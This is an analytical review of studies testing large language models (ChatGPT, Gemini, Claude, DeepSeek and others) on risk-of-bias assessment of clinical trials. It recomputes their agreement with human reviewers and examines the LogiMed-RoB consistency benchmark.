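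### What the highest kappa concealed

A reviewer who chose a model for RoB 2 by kappa alone would pick Gemini Flash 2.0, which identified only 5 percent of the trials that humans had rated as high risk. The published rates for all four models are consistent with a sample of 100 trials, 20 of them high-risk, which gives the following counts.

| Model | High-risk trials found (of 20) | Other trials wrongly rated high (of 80) | Accuracy, high or not | Balanced accuracy | Kappa, high or not | Published kappa, three ratings |
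|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT o3 | 11 | 18 | 73% | 66% | 0.28 | 0.06 |
| DeepSeek v3 | 10 | 16 | 74% | 65% | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| Grok 3 | 4 | 9 | 75% | 54% | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Gemini Flash 2.0 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 52% | 0.06 | 0.13 |

On whether a trial is at high risk, ranking the models by accuracy exactly reverses their ranking by balanced accuracy. A rater who never answered "high" would match Gemini's 80 percent accuracy.

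Gemini has the highest published kappa because kappa covers all three ratings and counts every exact match equally. Humans rated roughly half of the trials as low risk, and Gemini answered "low" much more often than the other models, so it probably matched more of those ratings. That agreement is of little use to someone who wants to keep flawed trials out of a meta-analysis. If reviewers excluded only the trials that Gemini rated as high risk, they would keep 19 of the 20 that humans rated as high risk. With ChatGPT o3, they would keep nine of the 20, but would also exclude 18 trials that humans had not rated as high risk. The difference between o3 and DeepSeek is not meaningful with only 20 high-risk trials, but the difference between either of them and Gemini is hard to explain by chance.

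Nyrhi and colleagues concluded that the models flagged too many trials. This fits three of them, which rated at least 94 percent of the trials that humans had concerns about as "some concerns" or "high", along with many that humans had rated as low risk. But Gemini missed more than half of the trials with any concern. Nyrhi and colleagues suggest a triage in which humans fully assess every trial that the model flags and check only a sample of the rest. With Gemini, most of the problem trials would be among those that humans only sample. With the other three, humans would assess nearly all of the problem trials but would save little reading.

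The F1 scores for RoB 1 make the models look much better than they are. Nyrhi and colleagues report scores of up to 0.92 for finding high-risk trials. F1 combines sensitivity with the share of a model's high-risk ratings that are right. For RoB 1, the researchers counted a trial as high risk if any of its seven domains was, and the published rates fit a sample in which 87 of 100 trials were high risk. Rating every trial in that sample as high risk would give an F1 of 0.93. The models' balanced accuracy was between 71 and 73 percent, which is better than on RoB 2 but rests on only 13 trials without a high-risk domain.

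### Missing protocols and reasoning models

To rate the fifth domain of RoB 2, selection of the reported result, a rater usually needs the trial's protocol or registration. When a protocol was missing, all four models failed to retrieve it, even when it was public, the prompt told them to look for it, and they had correctly identified the registration number. The researchers used the models through web chat with no additional features switched on, so this failure may be due more to the set-up than to the models.

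To see how much the missing protocols mattered, Nyrhi and colleagues used the human rating for this domain wherever a protocol was unavailable, then recalculated the overall ratings. The overall kappa went from 0.06 to 0.05 for ChatGPT o3 and from 0.12 to 0.19 for DeepSeek. Missing protocols therefore explain little of the low overall agreement. Nyrhi and colleagues attributed the low agreement mostly to the models' strictness.

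They were also surprised that DeepSeek v3 did as well as o3 and Grok 3, which, unlike DeepSeek v3, are reasoning models, trained to work through intermediate steps before they answer. This is weak evidence that reasoning doesn't help, because DeepSeek v3's lead over o3 on RoB 1 is far smaller than the margin of error, and it received the trial reports in a different way from the other models.

A more direct test suggests that it does. Liang, Sheffield and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieve-Then-Verify for Evaluating Evidence Support and Hallucination*, had GPT-5 apply RoB 2 to 97 trials at its default reasoning effort and again at the minimum. With similar answers merged, accuracy fell from 89.5 percent to 77.7 percent. Unlike the comparison between DeepSeek and o3, this test kept the model and the trials the same.

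### Whether the tool explains the gap

Nyrhi and colleagues suggest that models can handle simple categories, as in RoB 1, but do poorly when a tool requires judgement in context, as RoB 2 does. This is plausible, but the two sets of trials also came from different fields, and different teams had rated them. The RoB 2 ratings came from only six meta-analyses, some of which must have supplied more than the planned maximum of ten trials, because ten each would make only 60. One team's habits could therefore have had a large effect on the result. Humans also agree less on RoB 2, with a kappa of 0.16 in the first experiment by Minozzi and colleagues, and a model can't closely match ratings that another team of experts would not reproduce.

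The RoB 1 kappas also cover the ratings of seven separate domains, while the RoB 2 kappas cover only the overall rating, which a single divergent domain can change. This difference could produce a large gap even with a single tool. Rose, Bidonde and colleagues (2025), in *Using a Large Language Model (ChatGPT‐4o) to Assess the Risk of Bias*, had the model apply RoB 1 to 75 trials, each from a different Cochrane review, and compared its ratings with the consensus ratings in those reviews. Kappa was 0.54 for the randomization domain and 0.22 for the overall rating.

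Taneri (2025), in *Human Versus Artificial Intelligence*, had the same model, ChatGPT-4o, use RoB 2 to rate 84 trials from eight Cochrane reviews. The Cochrane ratings were again the reference standard. The published counts from the two studies can be compared directly.

| ChatGPT-4o, overall rating | RoB 1 (Rose and colleagues) | RoB 2 (Taneri) |
|---|---|---|
| Identical to Cochrane's rating | 51% | 60% |
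| Cohen's kappa, unweighted | 0.22 | 0.33 |
| High-risk trials found | 28 of 53 | 21 of 27 |
| Other trials wrongly rated high | 2 of 22 | 19 of 57 |
| Balanced accuracy, high or not | 72% | 72% |

Two of the figures for RoB 2 differ from those in Taneri's article. The article's kappa of 0.51 is a weighted kappa. The article also gives the sensitivity for high-risk trials as 53 percent, but its counts give 78 percent. The 53 percent is the share of ChatGPT's high-risk ratings that matched Cochrane's.

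ChatGPT-4o separated high-risk trials from the rest equally well with both tools, but it answered "high" more readily with RoB 2, where it was strict, than with RoB 1, where it was lenient. Some of the leniency is probably because Rose and colleagues gave the model only the methods section of each report, which often doesn't show how many patients dropped out. Taneri supplied the full reports.

This comparison has its own weakness, because 60 of Taneri's 84 trials came from a single review of exercise for Parkinson's disease. The choice of trials can affect agreement a great deal. *Assessing the Reliability of Large Language Models for Evaluation of Risk-of-Bias* (Nagao and Kawakita, 2026) used RoB 2 on 180 trials from reviews in an obstetrics journal, and ChatGPT-4o matched only 45 percent of the overall human ratings. The two studies used the same model and tool, but their agreement rates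 differ by 15 points, more than the nine-point difference between the two tools in the table.

Some evidence points the other way. *Assessing the risk of bias of clinical trials with large language models* (Vidor, Casiraghi and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on ROBUST-RCT, a newer tool with six core items. The study's preprint, *Assessment of Bias in Clinical Trials with LLMs Using ROBUST-RCT*, reports agreement with the human consensus of 0.46 to 0.69 on Gwet's AC2. On the same measure, Nyrhi and colleagues' four models scored 0.17 to 0.45 with RoB 2 and 0.51 to 0.55 with RoB 1. The human reviewers using ROBUST-RCT also agreed more with each other before discussing their ratings, with a kappa of 0.49, compared with 0.16 for RoB 2. Models may well agree more with people when using a tool that people apply more consistently. But the preprint's result is based on 54 assessments per model,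 and the trials were again different.

RoB 2 is probably somewhat harder for models, as it is for people, but we don't know how much harder, because none of these studies had the same people rate the same trials with both tools.

### Why the 2024 scores were so high

An earlier study, *Assessing the Risk of Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials* (Lai, Ge and colleagues, 2024), reported much better results with a version of the older tool. The 2023 versions of ChatGPT and Claude rated 30 trials, and ChatGPT matched the human consensus on 84.5 percent of ratings and Claude on 89.5 percent. Nyrhi and colleagues adapted its prompt but got only fair agreement, so the prompt was not enough to reproduce the result.

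The scores were high partly because of the tool, a modified version of RoB 1 that leaves out the "unclear" rating. The researchers also merged its four answers into just two, low and high risk. Five of its ten items ask about blinding (of patients, clinicians, data collectors, outcome assessors and data analysts), compared with two of seven in the original RoB 1. A model that had worked out how a trial was blinded could often get all five right. ChatGPT averaged 93 percent on these items and 76 percent on the other five, while Claude averaged 93 and 86 percent.

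The reference standard also favoured the models. It was the consensus of three senior experts on the research team who had also set the criteria in the prompt, so the prompt included the experts' own interpretation of the questions. Nyrhi and colleagues compared their models with ratings by other teams, whose conventions the prompt could not include.

Even so, the models made some basic errors. The prompt told them to answer "probably no" when a report called a trial "random" without explaining how the researchers produced the random sequence. The models often noted that the explanation was missing but still answered "probably yes". ChatGPT also identified only 17 percent of the cases where missing outcome data posed a high risk of bias, although its accuracy on that item was 78 percent.

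Members of the same group later tested a newer model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on RoB 2 in *Large Language Model–Assisted Risk-of-Bias Assessment in Randomized Controlled Trials* (Huang, Lai and colleagues, 2025). The model matched their own reviewers on an average of 74 percent of domain ratings. This was lower than the 2024 scores, which fits the view that RoB 2 is harder, but the model also had three ratings to choose from instead of two, which lowers accuracy by itself.

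### A feasibility study and a fine-tuned model

A more recent study seems to show high accuracy on RoB 2. In *Evaluating the Accuracy of Large Language Models in Risk-of-Bias Assessment*, Lai, Lin and Liu (2026) wrote the RoB 2 decision rules into a prompt and had OpenAI's o3-mini-high rate 29 trials from 11 Cochrane reviews, twice each. The article appeared in September 2026, but the researchers had collected the data by February 2025. They measured accuracy against Cochrane's ratings, with "some concerns" and "high risk" merged into one category. The model's accuracy on the five domains was 73.1 percent in the first run and 75.9 percent in the second. Its accuracy on the overall rating was 79.3 percent in the first run and 86.2 percent in the second.

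Cochrane's reviewers had rated most of the domains as low risk, so a rater who answered "low" every time would have been right on 78.6 percent of them, more often than the model in either run. The model identified some of the problems, with a balanced accuracy of 69 percent in the first run and 67 percent in the second. Once the categories are merged, a trial counts as risky if any domain does, so a model can flag the wrong domain and still get the overall rating right. The model's higher accuracy on the overall rating therefore does not mean that it judged whole trials better than individual domains. Nine of its ten errors on the overall rating were false alarms.

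Lai, Lin and Liu attributed 19 of the 74 disagreements to how the model extracted facts from the report and 55 to how it interpreted them. For example, where a report mentioned "centralized randomization" but not "allocation concealment", the model answered "some concerns", while the human reviewers inferred that the allocation had been concealed. The researchers also found what seemed to be a typing error in Cochrane's ratings of one trial, which they had used as the reference standard. Correcting it lowered the model's accuracy on one domain in the second run, because the model's answer had happened to match the mistake.

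All the models so far worked from a prompt alone. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead trained Google's Gemma 2, a small open model, on 4,321 RoB 1 ratings from 199 published reviews (*A Fine-Tuned Large Language Model Workflow to Support Risk of Bias Assessment*). Their model, TRoB-1, rates a passage that a person has selected from the trial report. They tested it on 161 ratings from 24 trials published in 2025, using the consensus of two experienced reviewers as the reference standard. They left out selective reporting, one of the domains on which human raters agree least.

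Two clinicians each selected passages for the full set. TRoB-1 matched the consensus on 73.9 percent of ratings with the first clinician's passages and 73.3 percent with the second's, compared with 60.2 and 52.2 percent for Gemma 2 without the extra training. The clinicians then checked every rating, which raised agreement to 82.0 and 84.5 percent. They never changed a correct rating to a wrong one, but they corrected only 13 of 42 errors in the first set and 18 of 43 in the second. They were better at catching missed high-risk ratings. TRoB-1 had found 15 or 16 of the 27, and the checks raised that to 20 and 23.

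It is unclear how much the model helped, because the clinicians did not rate any trials without it. The two reviewers who produced the reference standard had agreed on 93 percent of ratings before any discussion, while the two clinicians, both using TRoB-1, agreed on 77 percent. The clinicians took about half as long as the reviewers (455 and 488 minutes, against 947 and 1,088), but they were different people, and the reviewers could also consult protocols and trial registries. The first clinician spent most of the time, 330 minutes, finding passages for the model to read.

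The accuracy figures from these studies are hard to compare because the mix of ratings differs between samples. The last column of the table shows the accuracy a rater would have achieved by always giving the most common rating.

| Study | Tool | Ratings | Model's accuracy | Always the most common rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rose and colleagues | RoB 1 | Overall risk, 75 trials | 51% | 71% ("high") |
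| Taneri | RoB 2 | Overall risk, 84 trials | 60% | 62% ("some concerns") |
| Lai, Lin and Liu | RoB 2 | Five domains, 29 trials | 73% and 76% | 79% ("low") |
| Li and colleagues, before checks | RoB 1 | Six domains, 24 trials | 73% and 74% | 68% ("low") |

Only TRoB-1 was more accurate than a rater who read nothing, though the other models were still more informative than such a rater by balanced accuracy. The difference in quality between the 51 percent that Rose and colleagues report and the 76 percent in the feasibility study is much smaller than it looks.

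### GPT-5 and later models

Nagao and Kawakita provide the clearest evidence of progress, because they gave three models the same 180 trials and the same prompt. ChatGPT-5 matched 60 to 62 percent of the overall RoB 2 ratings across its runs, with a kappa of 0.36 to 0.40. ChatGPT-4o matched 45 percent and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 43 percent. ChatGPT-5 did about as well on the overall RoB 2 rating as the best of the four models in Nyrhi and colleagues' study did on the separate domains of RoB 1. All three models Nagao and Kawakita tested did badly on selective reporting, with 47 to 51 percent agreement, probably because they could not compare the article with the trial's registration.

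Liang and colleagues report far higher agreement for GPT-5, which gave the same overall rating as the human reviewers on 91 percent of trials. Its weighted kappa was 0.78, against 0.44 for o3-mini and 0.42 for GPT-3.5. Experts usually agree with each other much less than this on RoB 2. But all 97 trials came from one Cochrane review of mental health programmes, so the model had to match only one team. The review was published in 2023, two years before GPT-5, and may have been in its training data.

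The researchers then used GPT-5 to check whether passages from the trial reports supported each model's answers, and found support for 60 to 65 percent of the answers. That figure is probably too low, since the check used five short passages per question and found more support as the number of passages increased. Still, it is a reason not to take the kappa of 0.78 as typical.

Pietrancosta, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *The Systematic Assessment of GPT 5 versus Expert reviewers (SAGE) study* that the GPT-5 Pro series rated risk of bias with 83 percent accuracy, higher than human reviewers. They used five of their own reviews and a reference standard that combined GPT's output with human work. The model therefore had the same kind of advantage as a human rater who helps write the consensus.

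None of these studies tested a model from the second half of 2026, but researchers already use models newer than GPT-5 for this task. In *Impact of nutritional factors on the pharmacokinetics of ADHD medication*, a systematic review from November 2026, one person and Gemini 3.1 Pro rated the studies separately, using RoB 2 for the randomized trials. The person then re-examined the studies where the ratings differed.

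Rose and colleagues had calculated how much work such an arrangement could save. If a model replaces one of two reviewers, and a human settles the 49 percent of cases where the model and the remaining reviewer disagree, each trial takes 1.49 human assessments. Two humans who agree on 81 percent of trials, with a third settling the rest, need 2.19. By this arithmetic, a model that never agreed with the human would require two human assessments per trial, the same as two humans who always agreed. The calculation counts only labour, and the accuracy figures for these newer models don't show how many of the human's mistakes the model would repeat.

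## The same trials judged by two groups of humans

A model that disagrees with a set of human ratings may be wrong, but another group of humans might disagree with those ratings too. *Evaluating large language model performance in Risk of Bias assessments* (Gandhi, Shokravi and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of disagreement on the same trials. The researchers drew one trial at random from each of 50 meta-analyses that had used RoB 2 and collected the ratings published in those meta-analyses. Three of the researchers then rated each trial separately, without seeing the published ratings, and settled their differences by discussion or by asking a fourth. ChatGPT o3 also rated every trial from the full report.

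| Overall rating, 50 trials | Identical ratings | Weighted kappa (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Original authors and new panel | 54% | 0.36 (0.15 to 0.55) |
| ChatGPT o3 and new panel | 46% | 0.23 (0.00 to 0.43) |
| ChatGPT o3 and original authors | 36% | 0.14 (−0.04 to 0.30) |

The intervals overlap too much to be sure of the order. Still, a model that reproduced the panel's ratings perfectly would have scored only 54 percent against the original authors.

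The panel members agreed with one another on 70 percent of overall ratings, with a weighted kappa of 0.56. They were colleagues on one project, so they probably shared habits that the researchers who wrote 50 other papers did not. A study that reports only the agreement within its own team may therefore overstate how well an outside team would reproduce its ratings.

### Where the model was stricter

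Gandhi and colleagues published every rating, which makes it possible to count how strict each rater was and where.

| Overall rating | Original authors | New panel | ChatGPT o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 28 | 15 | 12 |
| Some concerns | 16 | 24 | 21 |
| High risk | 6 (12%) | 11 (22%) | 17 (34%) |

The model was stricter than both groups of humans, but how excessive that looks depends on which group it is compared with and what the ratings are used for. If reviewers kept only low-risk trials, they would keep 28 by the original authors' ratings, 15 by the panel's and 12 by the model's. The panel's count is much closer to the model's than to the original authors'.

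Gandhi and colleagues suspect that the original authors were lenient because low-risk trials make a meta-analysis look stronger. This is possible, but the study did not test it. Some of the published ratings look like mistakes. For example, the original authors rated one trial high risk for departures from the planned treatment but low risk overall, which RoB 2 allows only if the raters justify overriding its rule.

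Disagreement between humans does not fully explain the model's disagreement with them. The two human groups gave the same overall rating to 27 of the 50 trials. These should be the clearer cases, yet the model matched the shared rating on only 13 (48 percent), hardly more than its 46 percent agreement with the panel on all 50. It was stricter on 12 and more lenient on two. For one trial, both groups rated all five domains low risk, while the model rated four of them high.

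Disagreement between the humans could explain only part of the model's low score. A rater can match both standards on trials where they agree, but at most one where they differ. If the standards agree on a share *p* of trials, a rater's average accuracy against the two can be at most (1 + *p*) / 2. Here that limit is 77 percent, and the model averaged 41 percent.

The model found five of the 11 trials that the panel rated high risk. The original authors also found five, but they flagged only one trial that the panel had not rated high risk, while the model flagged 12. In three of the model's six misses, the panel had rated no domain high but had used its option to count several "some concerns" ratings as high risk overall. The model rated all three trials "some concerns". Without this option, the model would have found five of eight.

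Gandhi and colleagues think their prompt made the model too strict. It told the model to rely only on reported information, so the model may not have looked up trial registrations, which the panel did. The missing registrations probably explain few of the 12 false alarms, because registrations matter mainly for selective reporting. The model rated that domain high in only one of the 12 trials, and it rated three other domains high in the same trial. In seven of the 12, the panel had "some concerns" about a domain that the model rated high, so both ratings indicated a possible problem but differed on how serious it was.

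### One set of ratings, two scores

Huang and colleagues also compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet's ratings of their 40 trials with two human standards. Across the domains, the ratings agreed on average 74 percent of the time with a new consensus of three reviewers on Huang's team, and 65 percent of the time with Cochrane's published judgments. The rows for deviations cover 20 trials each because RoB 2 has different questions for the effect of being assigned to a treatment and the effect of keeping to it.

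| Domain | Model against Cochrane | Model against fresh consensus | Cochrane and fresh consensus agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomization | 75% | 85% | 80% |
| Deviations (effect of assignment) | 57.5% | 65% | 85% |
| Deviations (effect of adhering) | 50% | 55% | 95% |
| Missing outcome data | 70% | 83.8% | 85% |
| Measurement of the outcome | 67.5% | 76.3% | 67.5% |
| Selective reporting | 73.8% | 93.8% | 77.5% |

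On measurement of the outcome, the model agreed with Cochrane 67.5 percent of the time, and so did the three reviewers. Someone who saw only the model's figure could have blamed the model for a level of disagreement that also exists between human experts.

The difference was largest on selective reporting, where the model matched Cochrane on 73.8 percent of ratings and the fresh consensus on 93.8 percent. These percentages fit 80 model ratings, two for each trial, with 16 more matches to the fresh consensus than to Cochrane. The human groups disagreed on nine trials, or 18 ratings, and the model must have matched the fresh consensus on at least 16 of those. On the other 62 ratings, it matched both groups 58 or 59 times. The gap therefore comes from the nine disputed trials.

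The higher score may not be the fairer one. The three reviewers, like the model, read only the main text of each article. They noted whether a protocol was available but did not check the results against it, so the model may have matched them because both lacked the same information. Huang and colleagues had also refined their prompt on six other trials to match the same reviewers' answers. But Cochrane's ratings are a doubtful standard for this domain. Li and colleagues cite earlier research that found most of Cochrane's judgments on selective reporting wrong.

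Some of the disputes were about how much to assume. One report said only that the trial was randomized, and the Cochrane reviewers assumed this had been done properly because an experienced investigator had run the trial. The fresh panel of three reviewers rated only what the reports stated. The groups also disagreed about patient-reported outcomes when patients knew their treatment but the staff recording the outcome did not. Some Cochrane reviewers thought blinding the staff was enough to prevent bias, and the fresh panel did not.

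The domain on deviations is different, because the two human groups mostly agreed with each other and the model agreed with neither. Part of the reason is that the model's ratings did not always follow from its answers to the signalling questions under RoB 2's rules, which is an error whichever group is the standard. When Huang and colleagues applied the rules to those answers, the model's accuracy on the overall rating for the 20 adherence trials rose from 70 to 90 percent against either group. But both groups had rated all 20 trials high risk, so a rater who always answered "high" would have scored 100 percent.

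### Cochrane's ratings as a standard

*Poor Reliability between Cochrane Reviewers and Blinded External Reviewers* (2014) compared published Cochrane ratings of physical therapy trials with those of a new panel, using the older tool. Kappa for the overall rating was 0.02. The most common disagreement, in 45 of 108 trials, was that Cochrane's reviewers had rated the risk "high" and the panel rated it "unclear". The new panel was less willing to call a trial high risk, the reverse of what Gandhi and colleagues found, so researchers can't assume that published ratings are always too lenient.

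Cochrane's ratings also don't form a single standard, since a different team writes each review. *The judgement of biases included in the category “other bias”* (2019) surveyed one item of the older tool and found that Cochrane authors gave different ratings while citing the same explanation. A model tested on trials from many reviews therefore has to match conflicting conventions. Sahu (2026), in *Five methodological considerations for validating LLMs in risk of bias assessment*, criticised a test of Claude 2 for using Cochrane's ratings as its standard. A fresh consensus gives the model one consistent set of conventions to match, but those conventions may still be wrong.

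### Adjudicating disagreements between models and humans

The most direct way to check whether a strict model is wrong is to have someone re-examine the disagreements. Adam, Agai and colleagues (2026) did this for GPT-5-mini in *Large Language Model Risk of Bias Assessment for Studies in Environmental Health*. The model rated the risk of bias in 128 observational studies of the health effects of PFAS, a group of industrial chemicals, using a tool with four levels: low, probably low, probably high and high. Two experienced reviewers had rated eight domains of each study and reached a consensus, and the model received the passages they had used.

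On 85 of 1,007 ratings, the model and the human consensus fell on opposite sides of the line between "probably low" and "probably high". A subject expert read both justifications and rated these items again. The expert agreed with the humans on 40, agreed with the model on 26, and chose a rating between the two on 19. Counting the in-between ratings by which side of the line they fell on, the expert's ratings were on the humans' side for 47 items and the model's side for 38.

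The published counts also show roughly how often the model was right to be strict. It was stricter than the consensus on 75 of the 85 items and more lenient on ten. Even if the expert upheld all ten lenient ratings, the expert must also have upheld at least 28 of the strict ones. By this expert's judgement, then, the model found at least 28 problems that two reviewers had missed even after discussion, while the consensus had identified only 25 in the whole set. But by the same judgement, at least 37 of the 75 strict ratings were false alarms.

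The expert sided with the humans in all six disputes about blinding, where the model tended to penalise studies even if blinding could hardly have affected the outcome. The expert sided with the model in nine of the 14 disputes about confounding, meaning other differences between the groups that could explain a result. About 40 percent of the conflicts arose because the model treated missing information as a sign of bias, which the human reviewers usually did not.

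This is useful evidence, but the expert was not blinded to which rating came from the model and may have been biased for or against the model. The expert also did not recheck the other 922 ratings, which may contain errors that the model and the humans shared. Rechecking only the disagreements can raise a model's score but never lower it, because the ratings that already matched stay the same. A fairer test would hide the source of each rating and include a random sample of the ratings on which the model and the humans agreed.

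*Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* used blinded adjudicators to reassess the original reviews' ratings and create the standard for evaluating an automated system called otto-SR. Otto-SR's RoB 2 ratings scored 0.98 for agreement with this standard on Gwet's AC2. ChatGPT o3 scored 0.33 against Gandhi and colleagues' panel on the same measure. Otto-SR may be much better, but AC2 also tends to be high when most studies get the same rating, and the effect of the adjudication depends on which ratings the adjudicators reassessed.

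In everyday use, the adjudicator may be one of the two parties, as in *Impact of nutritional factors on the pharmacokinetics of ADHD medication*, the review that used Gemini 3.1 Pro. Such an adjudicator can catch a careless mistake but is less likely to catch a mistaken convention, because the same person is likely to apply it again.

### More raters, clearer questions and known flaws

Comparing a model with additional raters can show whether it is stricter than people in general or only stricter than the people in one study. The two annotators in the study by Chintalapati and colleagues differed much as models and humans do. One tended to answer "some concerns" or "high risk", while the other chose "low risk" when the information seemed sufficient. The same model could therefore have looked lenient when scored against the first annotator alone and strict when scored against the second. After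 rereading the official guidance together, the annotators agreed on every item.

Agreement can also depend on the reviewer's seniority. Bilgin and colleagues asked whether articles described their sensitivity analyses, which test whether a result holds under different assumptions. The models' ratings were closer to the senior reviewer's than to the junior reviewers'. That doesn't prove the models right, but it is a reason to doubt that the strict answer was a mistake.

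Sometimes humans and models disagree because the question is unclear, and neither is wrong. Van der Kuil, Coimbra and colleagues (2026), in *Using Human-LLM Disagreement to Improve Checklist-Based Quality Appraisal*, tested five models on a checklist of 21 yes/no items for studies that group people by how they change over time. On one item, the models matched the human rating only about 10 percent of the time. Coin tosses would match about half the time, so the models were probably interpreting the item consistently but differently from the humans.

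The researchers then replaced vague terms, split double questions and removed items that depended on earlier answers. Agreement rose, even after correction for chance. However, they had used the models' disagreements to decide what to change, and they compared the models' answers to the new questions with human answers to the old ones. The new questions may be clearer for everyone or may just suit the models better.

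Researchers can test raters without relying on human consensus by planting flaws in trial reports. For example, they could edit the report of a trial with well-concealed allocation to say that staff assigned patients by date of birth. A rater who did not then rate randomization as high risk would be wrong. The test must also include the unaltered reports, or a rater who flags everything would get a perfect score. It works best for flaws described explicitly in a report, but many of the disputes above were about what to conclude when a report omits the relevant details.

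Rose and colleagues mention a link between poor randomization and exaggerated effects, which offers a possible way to test who is right in those disputes. If the trials that only the model flags show larger effects than similar unflagged trials, the model is probably detecting real flaws. The test would need many trials, because effects also differ for other reasons.

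## Correct ratings reached by inconsistent reasoning: the LogiMed-RoB benchmark

Researchers can also test a model without a human consensus by checking whether its ratings follow from its own answers. RoB 2 makes this possible because a fixed rule turns the answers to its signalling questions into a proposed rating. *Can LLMs Follow Medical Expert Logic?* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark for this, LogiMed-RoB, and tests ten models on it. The benchmark contains 860 randomized trials and 14,820 queries. Most of the queries come from 626 RoB 2 assessments of 201 trials, and each assessment covers 22 questions about one result. The other 659 trials were assessed with the older tool, RoB 1, and are used to test whether models base their ratings on the right passages.

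### Three checks on a RoB 2 assessment

For each domain, the model answers the signalling questions and gives its own rating. In a separate step, it reads the five domain ratings and gives an overall rating.

The check on question order covers the ten questions that apply only after certain earlier answers. For example, a rater who says outcome data were available for nearly all patients should mark the follow-up questions on missing data as not applicable. The score is the share of these questions that the model was right to answer or skip.

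A program checks the domain ratings by applying the RoB 2 rules to the model's answers and comparing the results with the model's own ratings. The overall rating must equal the worst of the five domain ratings. An assessment is consistent from end to end only if it passes all three checks in full.

| Model | Question order | Domain ratings | Overall rating | Consistent from end to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
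| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.9% | 87.6% | 99.6% | 45.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 98.9% | 83.9% | 94.2% | 38.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97.2% | 79.2% | 100% | 29.9% |
| GPT 5.1 | 98.3% | 78.7% | 96.2% | 23.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 92.0% | 80.0% | 100% | 18.9% |
| Baichuan M3 | 94.0% | 72.6% | 99.3% | 11.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 80.8% | 51.4% | 99.4% | 1.4% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 73.0% | 61.5% | 99.8% | 1.3% |
| Baichuan M2 | 85.9% | 56.9% | 99.8% | 0.8% |
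| Llama 3.3 70B | 68.2% | 60.1% | 100% | 0% |

None of these figures involves a human rating. A model would score 100 percent in every column if it gave every trial the same set of answers and the ratings that follow from them.

### How small error rates add up

Gemini 3.1 Pro respected the question order 98.88 percent of the time. If its errors were independent, it would respect the order on all ten conditional questions in 89.4 percent of assessments (0.9888¹⁰). It actually did so in 89.0 percent.

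The model's domain ratings followed from its answers 95.13 percent of the time for randomization, 58.48 percent for deviations from the intended treatment, 87.91 percent for missing data, 97.47 percent for measurement of the outcome and 99.10 percent for selective reporting. If inconsistencies in the five domains were independent, all five ratings would be consistent in about 47.2 percent of assessments. The actual share was 46.75 percent, or 259 of the 554 assessments for which the model gave usable output. End-to-end consistency, which also requires the right question order and a matching overall rating, was 45.13 percent. These two requirements excluded only nine more assessments, so nearly all the assessments with an error in the question order also had an inconsistent domain rating.

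Huang, Tang and colleagues call this compounding "catastrophic", but for Gemini 3.1 Pro most of the loss comes from the domain on deviations. The product of the other four figures is 81 percent. Deviations was also the least consistent domain for eight of the ten models.

### An example that contradicts Cochrane's rule

An error in the benchmark may partly explain the low figure for deviations. In one published example, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered that patients and staff knew who was getting which treatment, that no deviations arose because of the trial, and that the analysis was appropriate. It rated the domain as low risk. Huang, Tang and colleagues count this as an error, saying that these answers lead to "some concerns". But the official guidance by Higgins and colleagues gives "low risk" for this combination of answers.

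The same sequence of answers does lead to "some concerns" under a separate rule, for reviews interested in the effect of keeping to a treatment. But the third question in that version is about whether additional treatments were balanced between the groups. The benchmark may therefore have applied one version's rule to the other version's questions. If so, the true share of Gemini's assessments with five consistent domain ratings could be between 47 and about 81 percent.

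There is some evidence against a coding error. In the deviations domain, the ratings the program derived from Gemini's answers matched the human ratings 67.5 percent of the time, while Gemini's own ratings matched 56.1 percent. A wrong rule should have made the derived ratings match less often. But human raters may sometimes apply the same wrong rule. D'Souza and colleagues, all experienced reviewers, wrote that if staff knew the assignments, a result could only be rated "some concerns" or "high risk" in this domain. The official table also allows "low risk" if no deviations arose from the trial.

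The benchmark is more clearly mistaken in another published example. Gemini rated four domains "some concerns" and the trial "high risk" overall. RoB 2 allows this when several domains raise concerns, but the benchmark counts it as a failure to follow the rule. The mistake hardly affects the results, since Gemini had only two mismatches of this kind in 554 assessments.

Raters may also override a proposed rating. *Assessing risk of bias in a randomized trial* (Higgins, Savović and colleagues, 2024) tells them to do so when a problem is not serious enough to justify a rating of "high". LogiMed-RoB counts every departure from the proposed rating as an error, whatever the reason. Most of the models' departures were probably not deliberate overrides, but the scores do not distinguish deliberate overrides from other departures.

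The prompts published with the benchmark explain the questions but don't include the tables that turn answers into ratings. The models apparently had to know those tables already, whereas a human reviewer can look them up or use Cochrane's spreadsheet, which applies them automatically. Huang, Tang and colleagues give no consistency figure for human raters, so we don't know how unusual 45 percent is.

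### How often an inconsistent rating was correct

A correct rating is less reassuring if the model's own answers point to a different one. Huang, Tang and colleagues report that this happened in 635 of Gemini 3.1 Pro's 2,769 domain ratings. That number cannot be right, because the consistency figures imply that only about 343 ratings, correct or incorrect, conflicted with the model's answers. For randomization alone, the paper lists 142 correct ratings that conflicted with the answers, but the consistency figures imply only about 27 conflicts in total.

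The same paper also includes a more believable comparison, which shows how often Gemini's own ratings matched the human ratings and how often the ratings derived by rule from its answers did.

| Domain | Own rating follows from answers | Own rating matches humans | Derived rating matches humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomization | 95.1% | 71.1% | 70.0% |
| Deviations | 58.5% | 56.1% | 67.5% |
| Missing outcome data | 87.9% | 60.3% | 63.4% |
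| Measurement of the outcome | 97.5% | 83.5% | 84.1% |
| Selective reporting | 99.1% | 68.6% | 69.1% |
| All five | 87.6% | 67.9% | 70.8% |

Across all five domains, the derived ratings matched the human ratings in about 80 more cases than Gemini's own ratings did. The derived ratings and Gemini's own ratings disagreed in 343 cases. Even if one of the two was correct in every such case, Gemini's own rating was correct in at most about 130 of them. So fewer than 5 percent of Gemini's domain ratings were correct but inconsistent with its answers.

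Gemini much more often gave a rating that followed from its answers but differed from the human rating. Its own rating differed from the human one 888 times, and at most 343 of those ratings were inconsistent with its answers. The remaining 545 or more, about a fifth of all its domain ratings, would pass a consistency check. The humans may have been wrong in some of these cases, but the check can't show that either.

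### Whether the model found the right passage

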